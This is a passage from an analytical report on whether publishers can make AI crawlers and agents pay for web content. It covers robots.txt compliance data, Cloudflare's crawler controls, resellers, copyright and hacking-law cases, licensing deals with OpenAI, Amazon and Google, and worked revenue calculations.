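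| Components are open and work together | x402 is open, but Cloudflare handles all billing for Pay Per Crawl |
| Groups can receive payment, and contributions need not be money | The Internet Licensing Collective pools fees |
| Systems don't track content after delivery | Pay per access complies, but pay per use depends on tracking |

The condition on tracking conflicts with pay per use, which many publishers want. Creative Commons fears that tracking content downstream would lead to the kind of control publishers have over copy-protected films and e-books.

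Creative Commons has also tried using the RSL format. *Integrating Choices in Open Standards* (2025) describes an option it helped add, which lets a site ask users of its content for a "good faith monetary or in-kind contribution". This requires no tracking, but a company could give very little in good faith, or nothing in bad faith.

Some advocates of free access think Creative Commons has conceded too much. Downes answered "Not a chance" when asked whether its conditions could protect an open web. His doubt is reasonable because nobody enforces the conditions, so site owners and payment companies can adopt only the parts that suit them.

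### What free reading costs a site

Publishers reply that machine traffic is expensive. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, says it keeps copies of popular pages on servers near its readers, so most visits cost little. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which cost more because they have to come from its main data centres. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, published the foundation's finding that bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. A bot's page view was therefore roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to fall into that most expensive group.

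Smaller institutions report similar trouble. In *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, a 2025 survey of museums, libraries and archives, 39 of 43 respondents had seen traffic rise recently, and 27 of those 39 blamed bots collecting training data. Institutions with a problem were more likely to respond, so the survey can't show how common the problem is. But these institutions want the public to use their collections, and free access has cost them money.

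The cost of serving pages justifies speed limits or a small fee, but not a price high enough to pay for reporting. Charging that much requires a separate argument, that free reading leaves the reporting unpaid. Nolly Evans of Dow Jones told Deck that bot traffic is growing astronomically while fewer people reach news sites. EFF calls such worries understandable, but its objection to the new standards includes no proposal for replacing the lost income.

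Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026), which takes the rights holders' side, argues that anyone weighing the benefits of free machine reading must also count the damage to the sources. It gives the example of Wikipedia, whose text helps train chatbots that compete with it and repeat its contents imperfectly. Losing visitors can hurt even a site that never wanted to sell its pages. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* reports the Wikimedia Foundation's concern that AI products often fail to credit Wikipedia, so fewer people discover it and become contributors.

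### Selling delivery instead of access

The Wikimedia Foundation says, "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not." Anyone may read and reuse Wikipedia, including commercially, but large companies can pay for a better way to receive it. The foundation's paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, offers the latest version of any article on request, a complete copy of each language edition, updated hourly, and a live stream of changes. Wikimedia Enterprise (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its customers.

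A company that buys the stream no longer needs to crawl millions of pages to find out which have changed, so selling it also reduces the load on the public site. Students and hobbyists can still use Wikipedia for free. The arrangement avoids both the toll that EFF fears and the tracking that Creative Commons opposes.

In the 2024–25 financial year, Wikimedia Enterprise brought in $8.3 million, 148% more than the year before, and cost $4.4 million to run. The service had its first full year of profit and had repaid the foundation's initial investment. The January 2026 announcement named five large customers for the first time, so income may have grown since.

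The sum is still small. It was 4% of the foundation's revenue, or about 13 cents a year for each of Wikipedia's 65 million articles. The foundation can put it towards servers because it doesn't pay for the articles, which volunteers write. A newspaper using the same model would have to give away its reporting and pay its reporters by charging for faster delivery. Few newspapers have anywhere near 65 million articles, and a company that wanted only a few articles could read them on the site for free.

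## Whether publishers can make agents pay

The Wikimedia Foundation can sell faster delivery without restricting who reads the articles. A newspaper that sells access has to keep out machines that don't pay, though it doesn't have to catch them all. An AI company will buy a page if that costs less than getting the same text another way, counting the work of getting past a block, the risk of a lawsuit and the harm done by an old or incomplete copy.

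An AI company might avoid paying the publisher by ignoring its refusal, reading the page with a crawler the publisher is afraid to block, or buying the text from someone else. The law affects how risky each option is.

### How often AI crawlers obey robots.txt

Most popular websites do not use robots.txt to disallow AI crawlers. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites on 25 November, of which 6,368 supplied a robots.txt file. Of these files, 16.8% disallowed OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, and 6.7% disallowed OpenAI's search crawler. AnswerIndex first published higher figures, 25.2% and 16.2%, because it had counted 715 sites that refused to provide the file as blocking all crawlers. Under the robots.txt standard, a crawler may treat such a site as having no rules.

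Estimates of how often bots obey robots.txt vary widely. Known Agents' *Agentic Web Index*, which draws on more than 5,000 websites, puts the rate at 98.5%. TollBit found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. Both companies have a commercial interest in these estimates, because Known Agents sells a service that writes robots.txt files and TollBit sells a gate for sites whose files bots ignore.

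The two figures can both be right, because Known Agents counts every kind of bot. In its data, ChatGPT-User, the program that opens a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, makes 3.3% of bot visits. If Known Agents counts each visit once and every other bot always follows the rules, ChatGPT-User could break them on 45% of its visits and the overall compliance rate would still be 98.5%.

TollBit's later data suggest that the problem is with these live fetches. PPC Land (2026) reports TollBit's finding that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed pages on European sites in the first half of 2026. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and You.com's Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had disallowed them by name.

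Some bypassing of robots.txt is declared policy. OpenAI says in its documentation that the file may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person asked for the page, and Perplexity and Google take the same view of their equivalents. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file. TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the operator never promised to obey the file, so its figures are better evidence of how well robots.txt works than of whether companies keep their word.

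OpenAI says it honours a site's refusal of its search crawler. A site that disallows both this crawler and ChatGPT's fetch bot therefore drops out of ChatGPT's search answers, but ChatGPT may still open its pages when a user asks. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, says such sites have given up visibility.

The academic study *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) compared how bots responded to three kinds of instruction. Bots were most likely to obey a request to wait between fetches and least likely to obey a request to stay away entirely, which a site needs them to obey before it can charge. AI assistants and AI search crawlers complied more than expected, second only to the crawlers of search-marketing companies. Public promises did not reliably predict compliance. PerplexityBot had fairly high compliance although it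 had not promised to obey, while the crawler of the marketing company BrightEdge had low compliance despite a promise.

### What a server can stop

A server can refuse to send a page, and many now do. Servers deliberately refused 23.8% of crawler requests in September 2026, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data. But Rijo (2026) reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that when the security company DataDome sent ten automated test visitors to 21,491 popular sites, 65.3% of the sites let all ten through and only 2.4% had full protection. DataDome sells such protection, so it benefits from finding that sites lack it.

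SEOmator's figures cover only crawlers that Cloudflare can recognise. Sites may therefore be much better at refusing bots that identify themselves than bots that don't, which gives operators a reason not to identify theirs. Cloudflare is trying to strengthen the incentive to be honest. Its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced continuous checks on whether the bots Cloudflare has verified still respect robots.txt and requests to slow down. Lee and Becker call the threat of losing trusted status across more than 20% of the web "a deterrent with teeth." It will deter companies that need that status, but not operators whose bots never applied for it.

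Publishers get a lot of unwanted traffic. Jonathan Roberts of People Inc. told Pachal that the company admits only 38 of the bots that try to read its sites. Fiona Spooner of the Financial Times described a single trial account that tried to open about a million articles in eight hours, from 700,000 internet addresses. That is about 35 articles a second but fewer than two per address, so a limit on articles per address would have missed it, while a limit on articles per account would have caught it immediately.

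Pages that anyone can open without an account have no such limit, so the site has to guess which visitors are machines, and wrong guesses cost it money. Suppose a site has a million human visits a month, each worth one cent in advertising, and 50,000 visits from agents that look like people. A filter that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly turns away 1% of the people loses $100 of advertising. If every agent it caught came back and paid a tenth of a cent, the site would earn $47.50. If each paid one cent, the site would earn $475, so at that price the filter would cover its losses if at least about a fifth of them paid.

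### Google's single crawler

Publishers could easily block Googlebot, since it identifies itself, but Google supplies more than 90% of the referrals that Cloudflare tracks. *Cloudflare tightens AI crawler controls for publishers* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Cloudflare's claim that, as a result, Google can read about twice as much content as the leading AI companies. If so, Google has less need to pay for pages than any of its rivals.

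In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that from 15 September it would treat a crawler with several purposes according to the strictest rule that applied to any of them. A customer who had blocked training would also have blocked Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot, and might have disappeared from search results. The plan favoured companies such as OpenAI that already run separate crawlers for different purposes, and put pressure on Google to do the same.

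Cloudflare softened the rule before it took effect. In August it said that mixed-purpose crawlers could keep reaching sites that disallow training if the crawlers' operators let site owners verify how their pages are used, according to PPC Land. Cloudflare then introduced an "Accountable" label for such crawlers in *Have it both ways* (2026), under a scheme shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Site owners can now choose among four settings for training, according to Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026).

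| Setting | Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot | Crawlers used only for training |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Admitted, with a request in robots.txt not to train on the pages | Blocked |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked everywhere, including for search | Blocked everywhere |

About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, and fewer than 1% block search. For sites that had already opted out of training, Cloudflare now adds a no-training request to robots.txt and does not block the three most important mixed crawlers, which collect pages for both search and training. Google and Apple honour such requests, and Microsoft plans to from early 2027 (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*). For these crawlers, the sites are therefore relying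 on a request again. The threat of a block probably helped to get that request honoured, but Cloudflare did not block the crawlers for customers who wanted to stay in search.

The compromise also doesn't cover the AI answers at the top of Google's results, which have reduced visits to publishers' sites. Cloudflare (2026) counts these answers as search, so a site that disallows training still supplies material for them. A site can keep its pages out of the answers by forbidding Google to show extracts, but its ordinary search results then lose their extracts too.

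Regulators in Britain and the European Union are examining how Google uses publishers' pages in its AI products. In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the authority to set rules for the company's conduct. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI summaries, and out of the training of its other AI products, while staying in ordinary results. Google would operate the controls, and the proposal did not require it to run a separate crawler for AI. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation, which does not in itself oblige Google to change anything. The Commission is examining whether Google uses publishers' pages for AI answers without paying them, and without letting them refuse unless they give up their place in search.

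A right to refuse would give a site acting alone limited bargaining power, because Google could usually write the summary from other sites' pages. A site that opted out would lose any clicks from the summary, and its ordinary search result would still appear below the summary. Google would have a reason to pay only if enough sites refused together for the summary to disappear or become much worse. So far, Google's pilot payments are on terms that Google offers.

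### Why a reseller's price limits the publisher's

Developers whose agents get pages from resellers such as Exa, Parallel or Tavily never see a publisher's refusal, such as a 402 (payment required) reply, because the reseller did the crawling. Parallel, which investors valued at $2 billion in April 2026, says more than 100,000 developers use its tools. Roberts told Pachal that such companies "do not create things, they resell things," and that they take the content for free.

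Suppose a publisher charges *p* for a page and a reseller sells the same text for *r*. The buyer might value the publisher's version slightly more, by an amount *d*, because it is fresher or carries less legal risk. The buyer will choose the publisher only if *p* is no more than *r* + *d*.

Exa charges a tenth of a cent a page, so if *d* is zero, a publisher can't charge the same buyer more than that. To charge one cent, the publisher needs a version worth nine-tenths of a cent more than Exa's. At one cent a fetch, the newspaper would earn $40 from the tax guide that an AI system consulted 4,000 times in a month. The system could get the same 4,000 copies from Exa for $4, and the newspaper would receive none of that money unless it had a contract with Exa.

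For many pages, *d* may be negative. A reseller delivers clean text from thousands of sites through one account and one bill, while an agent that buys directly has to deal with each site's payment system and strip the menus out of each page. A publisher whose page is no fresher would then have to charge less than Exa does, which Pay Per Crawl's minimum price prevents.

Fresh information is a publisher's best protection against resellers. A report that a court has just blocked a merger might be worth a great deal to a trader's agent for ten minutes, before any reseller has copied it. Resale therefore limits prices most for archives and reference pages, and least for live news and data that changes by the hour.

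A publisher could try to charge the reseller's crawler more than other crawlers. At one cent a fetch, Exa would recover its payment after selling the page ten times, and at $5 it would need 5,000 sales. But the publisher would have to guess how many copies the reseller would sell, and the reseller would buy only if it had no other way to get the page. Text can often be obtained elsewhere. In October 2025 Reddit, which sells licences for its users' posts, sued Perplexity and several data companies, alleging that they had collected its posts from Google's results pages. If so, Reddit's agreement with Google to be searchable gave companies that had no agreement with Reddit a way to get its posts.

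Unless Exa is selling at a loss, its resale price also shows that it can find, fetch, store and deliver an average page without the publisher's help for less than a tenth of a cent. Well-defended pages presumably cost more. But the low cost of an average page suggests that technical barriers alone add very little to what a publisher can charge for it, and that higher prices depend on the law.

### What courts have decided about copying

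American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts look mainly at the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Trial judges reached different results in three AI cases in 2025.

In February, a judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries written by the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to train a competing search tool for lawyers. Ross, whose tool didn't generate text, appealed.

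In June, a judge in San Francisco ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Two days after the Bartz ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that in many cases, flooding the market with competing AI-generated works would defeat a claim of fair use.

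These rulings don't settle what an AI company owes a news site. But Bartz suggests that how a company obtained its copies can matter more than what it did with them, which makes some of the evidence in The New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft awkward for OpenAI. *AI is consuming human knowledge* (Wagman, 2026) quotes unsealed filings in which a researcher told OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall" and he replied, "ah nice." The Times sued in December 2023. As of October 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft were still arguing fair use, and the court had not ruled on it.

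The New York Times case is largely about training. Lawsuits against Perplexity by Dow Jones and the New York Post in 2024, and by the Times in December 2025, are closer to what agents do, because they concern answers Perplexity writes from pages it has fetched. Fair use may be harder to establish there, since the answer can replace a visit to the article it came from. An answer that takes only facts would escape a copyright claim, but in November 2025 a New York judge let publishers pursue a claim that summaries by the AI company Cohere followed their articles too closely.

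Another ruling gives publishers a reason to use server blocks. The media company Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed a technical protection by ignoring robots.txt. In December 2025 the judge in the New York Times case rejected this, reasoning that the file asks crawlers to stay out and doesn't control access. A server that withholds a page until somebody pays has a better claim to be an access control, so it may put a publisher in a stronger legal position than robots.txt does, even if some crawlers get past it.

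The US government is not pressing AI companies to pay. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) describes recommendations that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026. The White House treated AI training as fair use but left the question to the courts, and it suggested only voluntary licensing. The paper also cites a count of 97 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States by the end of that month.

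Copyright owners in the European Union can opt their works out of data mining with a machine-readable notice, so a robots.txt line that is only a request in America may have legal force there. In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer whose picture was included in LAION, a public dataset for training image models. It found that terms written in ordinary language on the photo agency's website did not count as a machine-readable refusal when the picture was copied in 2021.

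A month earlier, a Munich court had held that OpenAI infringed the rights of German songwriters because its models had memorised lyrics and could reproduce them, and that the exception for text mining did not cover this. By contrast, the High Court in London held in the same month, in a case the picture agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, that a model that does not store copies of pictures is not itself an infringing copy. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

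In the European case most relevant to agents, the Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its chatbot's summary of a news article. A Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how copyright and the separate rights of press publishers apply.

The value of these decisions in a negotiation depends on the size of the claim. Suppose a newspaper has registered 20,000 articles with the US Copyright Office before an AI company copies them. Statutory damages normally start at $750 a work, so if the court counted each article separately, the company would risk at least $15 million. With a 10% chance of losing, it should be willing to pay up to $1.5 million to settle, before legal fees. A final ruling that training is fair use would cut that amount to zero, while the opposite ruling would raise it to $15 million. A hobbyist with no registrations could recover only actual losses, perhaps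 a few dollars a page, and few lawyers would take the case. Litigation therefore helps the publishers that already get direct deals much more than the sites for which Cloudflare designed Pay Per Crawl.

### Agents that use a person's account

When an agent signs in to a website, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies as well as copyright. The act, the main American law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. A federal appeals court found in 2022, in a case between the data company hiQ and LinkedIn, that collecting pages open to everyone probably doesn't break this law. The same court had ruled in 2016 that the company Power Ventures broke it by continuing to enter Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the account holders had given it permission.

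Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon said Comet concealed that an AI agent was doing the shopping. Perplexity replied that its agent needed only the customer's permission. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of password-protected parts of Amazon's store, but an appeals court then suspended the order.

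A newspaper would face the same dispute over a subscriber's agent. Under Bandara and colleagues' rule, the agent could read whatever the subscriber can. If Amazon's argument prevails, a newspaper could forbid this, or charge extra for a subscription that includes an agent. If Perplexity's argument prevails, one subscription would cover both the subscriber and the agent, and the newspaper could only raise its price for everyone or limit how many articles an account may open.

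The table sets out how the open questions would affect what publishers can charge.

| Question | If publishers win | If AI companies win |
|---|---|---|
| Does training need a licence? | Old archives gain value, and past copying must be paid for | A copy made before the site closed stays free |
| Does an answer that closely follows an article infringe? | Pay per use has a legal basis | Publishers can charge for the fetch but not for the answer |
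| Is it unlawful to get past a server's block? | Even an imperfect block raises the risk of taking pages | A block is worth only what it stops |
| Can a site exclude a subscriber's agent? | Publishers can sell agent access separately | The subscription already pays for the agent |

### Whether partial enforcement is enough

Supporters of charging reply that leaks matter less than they seem, because the biggest buyers want a lawful and dependable supply. Jurcys and Fenwick argue that a licence gives an AI company reliable, better data and lowers its legal risk, and they count about 280 licensing deals by April 2026. A licensed feed also keeps working when a site changes its layout or tightens its defences. Few firms that serve customers such as banks and hospitals would want to tell them that their answers came from pages scraped covertly.

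Google and Apple honour requests not to train on publishers' content, and OpenAI honours refusals of its search crawler, although nothing technical compels them to. But a company that obeys the rules doesn't have to buy anything. It can read what is free, skip what isn't, and still have a lawful and dependable supply of content. Publishers can therefore keep out large companies that follow the rules, but can sell them access only to pages they would miss.

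AI companies may also have signed the deals as much because of legal uncertainty as because they wanted reliable data. If so, rulings in their favour would shrink the deals. Dealmaking already seems to be slowing. Pachal quotes a publishing executive who said at a London meeting that talks with AI companies had all but stopped. Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant who maintains a database of AI projects in newsrooms, regards the market for deals with model makers as effectively closed.

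*Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*, a commentary on the July plan, predicts that new limits on crawling will hurt smaller developers most, partly because the largest companies already hold older copies of much of the web. Many smaller developers will buy from resellers instead. If enforcement is only partial, large AI companies could end up signing contracts with the largest publishers and small developers buying resold text, while most sites have no buyer.

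That outcome would make resellers the most useful companies for publishers to pursue. There are few of them, they are easy to locate, and they have investors. They already count every page they sell, so they could pay a royalty on each sale without a new way to measure use. At Exa's current price, a 50% royalty would give a publisher 50 cents for every thousand pages that agents read.

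## How much money reaches publishers, and which ones

Most of the licence money that publishers have disclosed comes from direct deals with AI companies. The largest deals bring in tens of millions of dollars a year. Whether that can sustain a publisher depends on what it earned before and how many visits it now loses to AI products.

### Direct deals and total revenue

The largest known deal in journalism is between OpenAI and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists it at more than $250 million over five years, in cash and credits for OpenAI's products. That comes to about $50 million a year. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. The agreement lets Amazon train on the Times's work and use extracts from its stories and recipes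 in products such as Alexa, according to Wolff, Sholder and Safran (2026) in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*.

Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* puts OpenAI's payments to Dotdash Meredith, the magazine group now called People Inc., at $16 million a year or more. The figure is approximate because it appears to be four times a quarterly rise of $4.1 million in licensing revenue, most of which came from OpenAI. The table compares these deals, and Google's deal with Reddit, with the total revenue in each seller's annual results.

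| Seller and buyer | Payment per year | Seller's annual revenue | Payment as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, from OpenAI | About $50 million | $8.5 billion (to June 2025) | 0.6% |
| The New York Times, from Amazon | $20–25 million | $2.6 billion (2024) | 0.8–1.0% |
| Dotdash Meredith, from OpenAI | About $16 million | $1.8 billion (2024) | 0.9% |
| Reddit, from Google | $60 million | $1.3 billion (2024) | 4.6% |

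News Corp also has a deal with Meta. If it is as large as the OpenAI deal, the two together account for about 1.2% of News Corp's revenue.

Rob Kelly, who founded Media and the Machine and keeps a list of public deals, thinks revenue is the wrong comparison for licence fees. He argues in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that the fees are almost pure profit, because the publisher has already paid for the articles. A newspaper group with a 10% profit margin would have to sell another $500 million of advertising and subscriptions to match the profit from $50 million in fees.

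Losing an online reader saves a publisher almost nothing, so the lost revenue is nearly all profit too. News Corp's fee from OpenAI therefore makes up for the damage only if AI products reduce the company's revenue by less than about 0.6%. Signing may still make sense, since AI answers would draw readers away with or without a contract.

Some contracts combine a fixed payment with a variable one. Media and the Machine describes a $25 million deal in which OpenAI pays the German publisher Axel Springer a one-time fee for training and a larger annual fee for continuing use. Microsoft paid the academic publisher Taylor & Francis more than $10 million for initial access and owes further payments through 2027. Unlike a single payment for an archive, these contracts make the buyer pay again for new material.

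### What AI companies buy now

Early deals mostly sold archives as training data. By Kelly's count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but training is now the main purpose of only 40 to 50 percent. Deals that give AI companies live access to content or require them to credit its source rose from 2 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, according to Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), and Kelly projected 34 for 2026. A single deal can cover both training and live access, so the two sets of figures overlap.

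The change favours publishers that produce new material every day. An AI company can keep an archive it has already copied, but it needs continued access to get the latest news. The Associated Press, for example, supplies real-time news for Google's Gemini chatbot.

Some sellers now want customers more than fees. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, has a deal with OpenAI that puts a quote-request button in ChatGPT's answers, so someone who asks about plumbers can become a sales lead for Yelp without visiting its site. Kelly expects The New York Times to settle its lawsuit against OpenAI on similar terms, with subscriptions, games and recipes sold inside the answers. This would suit a company with a well-known subscription, but a site that relies on advertising has nothing comparable to sell there.

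Kelly wrote in June 2026 that licensing was accelerating, whereas a publishing executive had told a London meeting that talks with AI companies had all but stopped. Kelly's own list of public deals suggests something in between. It then had 91 deals, 12 from 2023 and 28 from 2024, which leaves 51 for 2025 and the first half of 2026. He says 2025 had fewer deals than 2024, so at least 24 must have come in the first half of 2026, or about four a month. By late September the list had reached 99, an increase of between two and three a month. These numbers are small, and companies may announce less over the summer, but they are consistent with licensing having slowed since the spring without stopping.

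Public deals may also be a poor guide to the whole market. JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, told Kelly that 50 to 100 private deals might exist for every public one. Jurcys and Fenwick give a figure of about 280 deals by April 2026, but their footnote cites a web page from February 2025, so the figure doesn't help to date a slowdown. In Britain, the Publishers Association expects the number of book and journal publishers that license to AI companies to almost double this year, according to STM's *UK Publishers Association publishes comprehensive account of AI content licensing*. The association is a trade body with an interest in showing that a market exists, because courts weigh harm to a licensing market when they consider fair use.

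### Google's payments for AI answers

Google has avoided the large lump sums that OpenAI pays. It already pays more than 3,000 publications, platforms and content providers for extended display rights and other ways of delivering their content. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* cites a report that publishers who refuse broad AI rights may lose such fees. If so, some apparent AI licensing income would be money publishers were already receiving.

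A separate programme, the AI contribution pilot, pays sites whose pages help Google write its AI search answers or Gemini's replies. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* revealed its scale in September 2026. One site that joined early was earning more than $1 million a year, a meaningful part of its revenue. Another had earned $50,000 to $60,000 in a few months. Several smaller sites had received less than $1,000 over several months.

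For several small and midsize sites, Google's payments came to less than a tenth of 1% of their advertising revenue. At that rate, a site that sells $500,000 of advertising a year would get less than $500. *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026) corrects some coverage that presented this share as the average for all participants. If the $1 million that one site gets from Google were a tenth of 1% of its advertising revenue, that revenue would be $1 billion.

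Google does not explain how it calculates the payments. Participants see a monthly total in Search Console, Google's tool for site owners, and some told The Information that the amount changes without any stated reason. Google does state one condition on its help page, quoted in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026). A page earns money only if it contributes significantly while the model is generating the answer. A page that Google only uses afterwards, to confirm a fact or as a link, earns nothing, so a publisher can appear as a source in an answer without being paid. Yahoo's licence with the Internet Licensing Collective, by contrast, may pay for a fact-check, though less than for displayed text.

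The results so far don't show what Google would pay the largest publishers. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) found that the pilot appealed more to small and midsize publishers, and Rijo reports that several larger ones have stayed out, hoping for a better offer. Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the programme looked like a legal fig leaf. Paying 100 sites gives Google something to show regulators in Britain and the European Union, even if most of them receive very little.

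### How many paid fetches replace one visit

Cloudflare, Amazon and TollBit have not published what publishers earn from their pay-per-access systems, so there is no comparable figure for these. Kelly believed in September that ProRata, a start-up that promises publishers a share of the revenue from its AI answers, had not yet paid any of them.

At Pay Per Crawl's minimum price, a million fetches bring in $1,000 before fees. If an ordinary visit earns the site two cents in advertising, that equals the income from 50,000 visits, or one visit for every 20 paid fetches.

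That assumes that machines fetch as many pages after the site starts charging as they did before. Some operators will stop, and others will fetch a page once and keep it. If *p* is the price of a fetch, *v* the value of a visit, and *s* the share of fetches that continue after charging begins, then to break even the site must have had *v*/(*ps*) fetches before charging for every visit it has lost. The table gives that number for a visit worth two cents.

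| Price per fetch | All fetches survive | Half survive | One in 10 survives | One in 100 survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cent | 20 | 40 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1 cent | 2 | 4 | 20 | 200 |
| 5 cents | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 | 40 |

Raising the price of a fetch from a tenth of a cent to one cent increases revenue only if more than a tenth of the fetches continue. Competition from resellers makes this less likely.

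Whether a site gets enough fetches to replace lost revenue depends on how much of its traffic comes from AI companies. Suppose a site with a million visits a month loses 300,000 of them to AI answers, which costs it $6,000 a month. The remaining 700,000 visits average two pages each, or 1.4 million pages. Across Cloudflare's network in October 2026, AI bots made 18 requests for every 100 that people made. At that ratio, the site would get about 252,000 AI fetches a month. If AI companies paid a tenth of a cent for each, the site would earn $252. To recover the $6,000, it would have to charge 2.4 cents a fetch, and AI companies would have to keep fetching just as much. If they made only a tenth as many fetches, it would have to charge 24 cents.

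A news site might attract far more AI crawling than the average site on Cloudflare's network. If it attracted ten times as much, and one in ten fetches continued after it began charging, it could recover its losses at 2.4 cents a fetch. But a site that also sells subscriptions loses more for each visit it no longer gets. If one visit in 5,000 leads to a subscription worth $100, each visit is worth another two cents, which doubles every number in the table.

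Charging works better when the fetches come from an agent doing a task. An agent might open 20 pages where a person would have opened four, so five fetches replace each lost visit. At one cent each, those fetches would earn five cents, compared with two cents for the visit, and publishers would break even if two-fifths of the fetches continued after charging began. At a tenth of a cent each, they would earn half a cent, a quarter of what the publishers lost. For now, there are too few such fetches to add much revenue. In October, user-triggered fetches made up 3.9% of AI bot requests. For this site, that would be fewer than 10,000 fetches a month that it could recognise and charge for, worth less than $100 at one cent each.

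### How the money divides between publishers and authors

Publishers that sign direct deals don't necessarily pass any of the money on to the people who wrote the articles. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 public deals for text, images and other data, which companies such as publishers, picture libraries and social networks collect and sell. Disclosed payments totaled $677.3 million, and Jia and colleagues conclude that the share going to the people who made the data (the "generators") rounds to zero.

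News Corp's $250 million is 37% of the disclosed total, and 57 of the 73 deals have no disclosed amount. Reddit had sold data licences worth $203 million by early 2024, but the users who wrote the posts got none of it. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books is more than twice the disclosed total for all the deals. Anthropic does not appear as a buyer in Kelly's list of public licences, though it may have bought some privately.

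The claim that creators get almost nothing is harder to establish than Jia and colleagues suggest. Only six of the 73 deals mention sharing money with creators, and only one of the six gives a sum, $2,500. According to *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Microsoft paid $5,000 per book in a deal with the publisher HarperCollins, which splits the fee equally with the author. The $2,500 therefore appears to be one author's payment for one book, not the total that authors received. If 1,000 authors accepted, they would have received $2.5 million. The evidence shows that few deals disclose a share for creators, but not that creators got a negligible amount.

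The shares that are public vary a lot. The French newspaper Le Monde gives journalists 25% of what it earns from its agreements with OpenAI and Perplexity. Whether a publisher needs an author's consent to license a book for AI training depends on the contract. The Authors Guild's *AI Licensing for Authors* maintains that a standard publishing agreement does not include this right, so publishers must ask first. American staff reporters are in a weaker position, because their employers usually own the copyright in their articles.

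A small payment can matter to a freelance writer. British authors make £7,000 a year from self-employed writing, according to a chart by CREATe, a Glasgow research centre for copyright and the creative industries. A single payment of $2,500 would be roughly a quarter of that. CREATe's *Copyright and AI* (2025), a response to the British government's consultation, proposed a right to "equitable remuneration", which would give authors, artists and performers a share of the licence revenue that intermediaries negotiate. This would help creators whose publishers have a deal, but not a local paper or specialist site that no AI company wants to sign.

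Kelly says midsize publishers need the income but cannot easily negotiate for it, while the largest have lawyers who can negotiate and many of the smallest mainly want people to discover them. Google's pilot reaches some midsize publishers.

### Traffic after publishers blocked AI crawlers

A publisher that blocks AI crawlers to sell them access may also lose human readers. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, looked for this effect at 30 large news sites, including CNN, The New York Times and The Guardian. They used old copies of each site's robots.txt file to find the week in which it first disallowed an AI crawler. Twenty-four of the sites did so, mostly in the second half of 2023.

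Zhao and Berman then compared the change in weekly visits at sites that had blocked with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not yet blocked or never did. For example, if visits fell by 10% at the first group and 3% at the second, the estimated effect of blocking would be a fall of about 7%. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Their traffic moved together in the weeks before blocking, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

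Zhao and Berman's main comparison covered the first six weeks after a site blocked and used three sets of traffic data. The table converts their estimates to percentages.

| Traffic data | Estimated change in visits | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb, estimates of all visits | −7.1% | −13% to −0.7% |
| Semrush, estimates of all visits | −6.7% | −14% to +0.7% |
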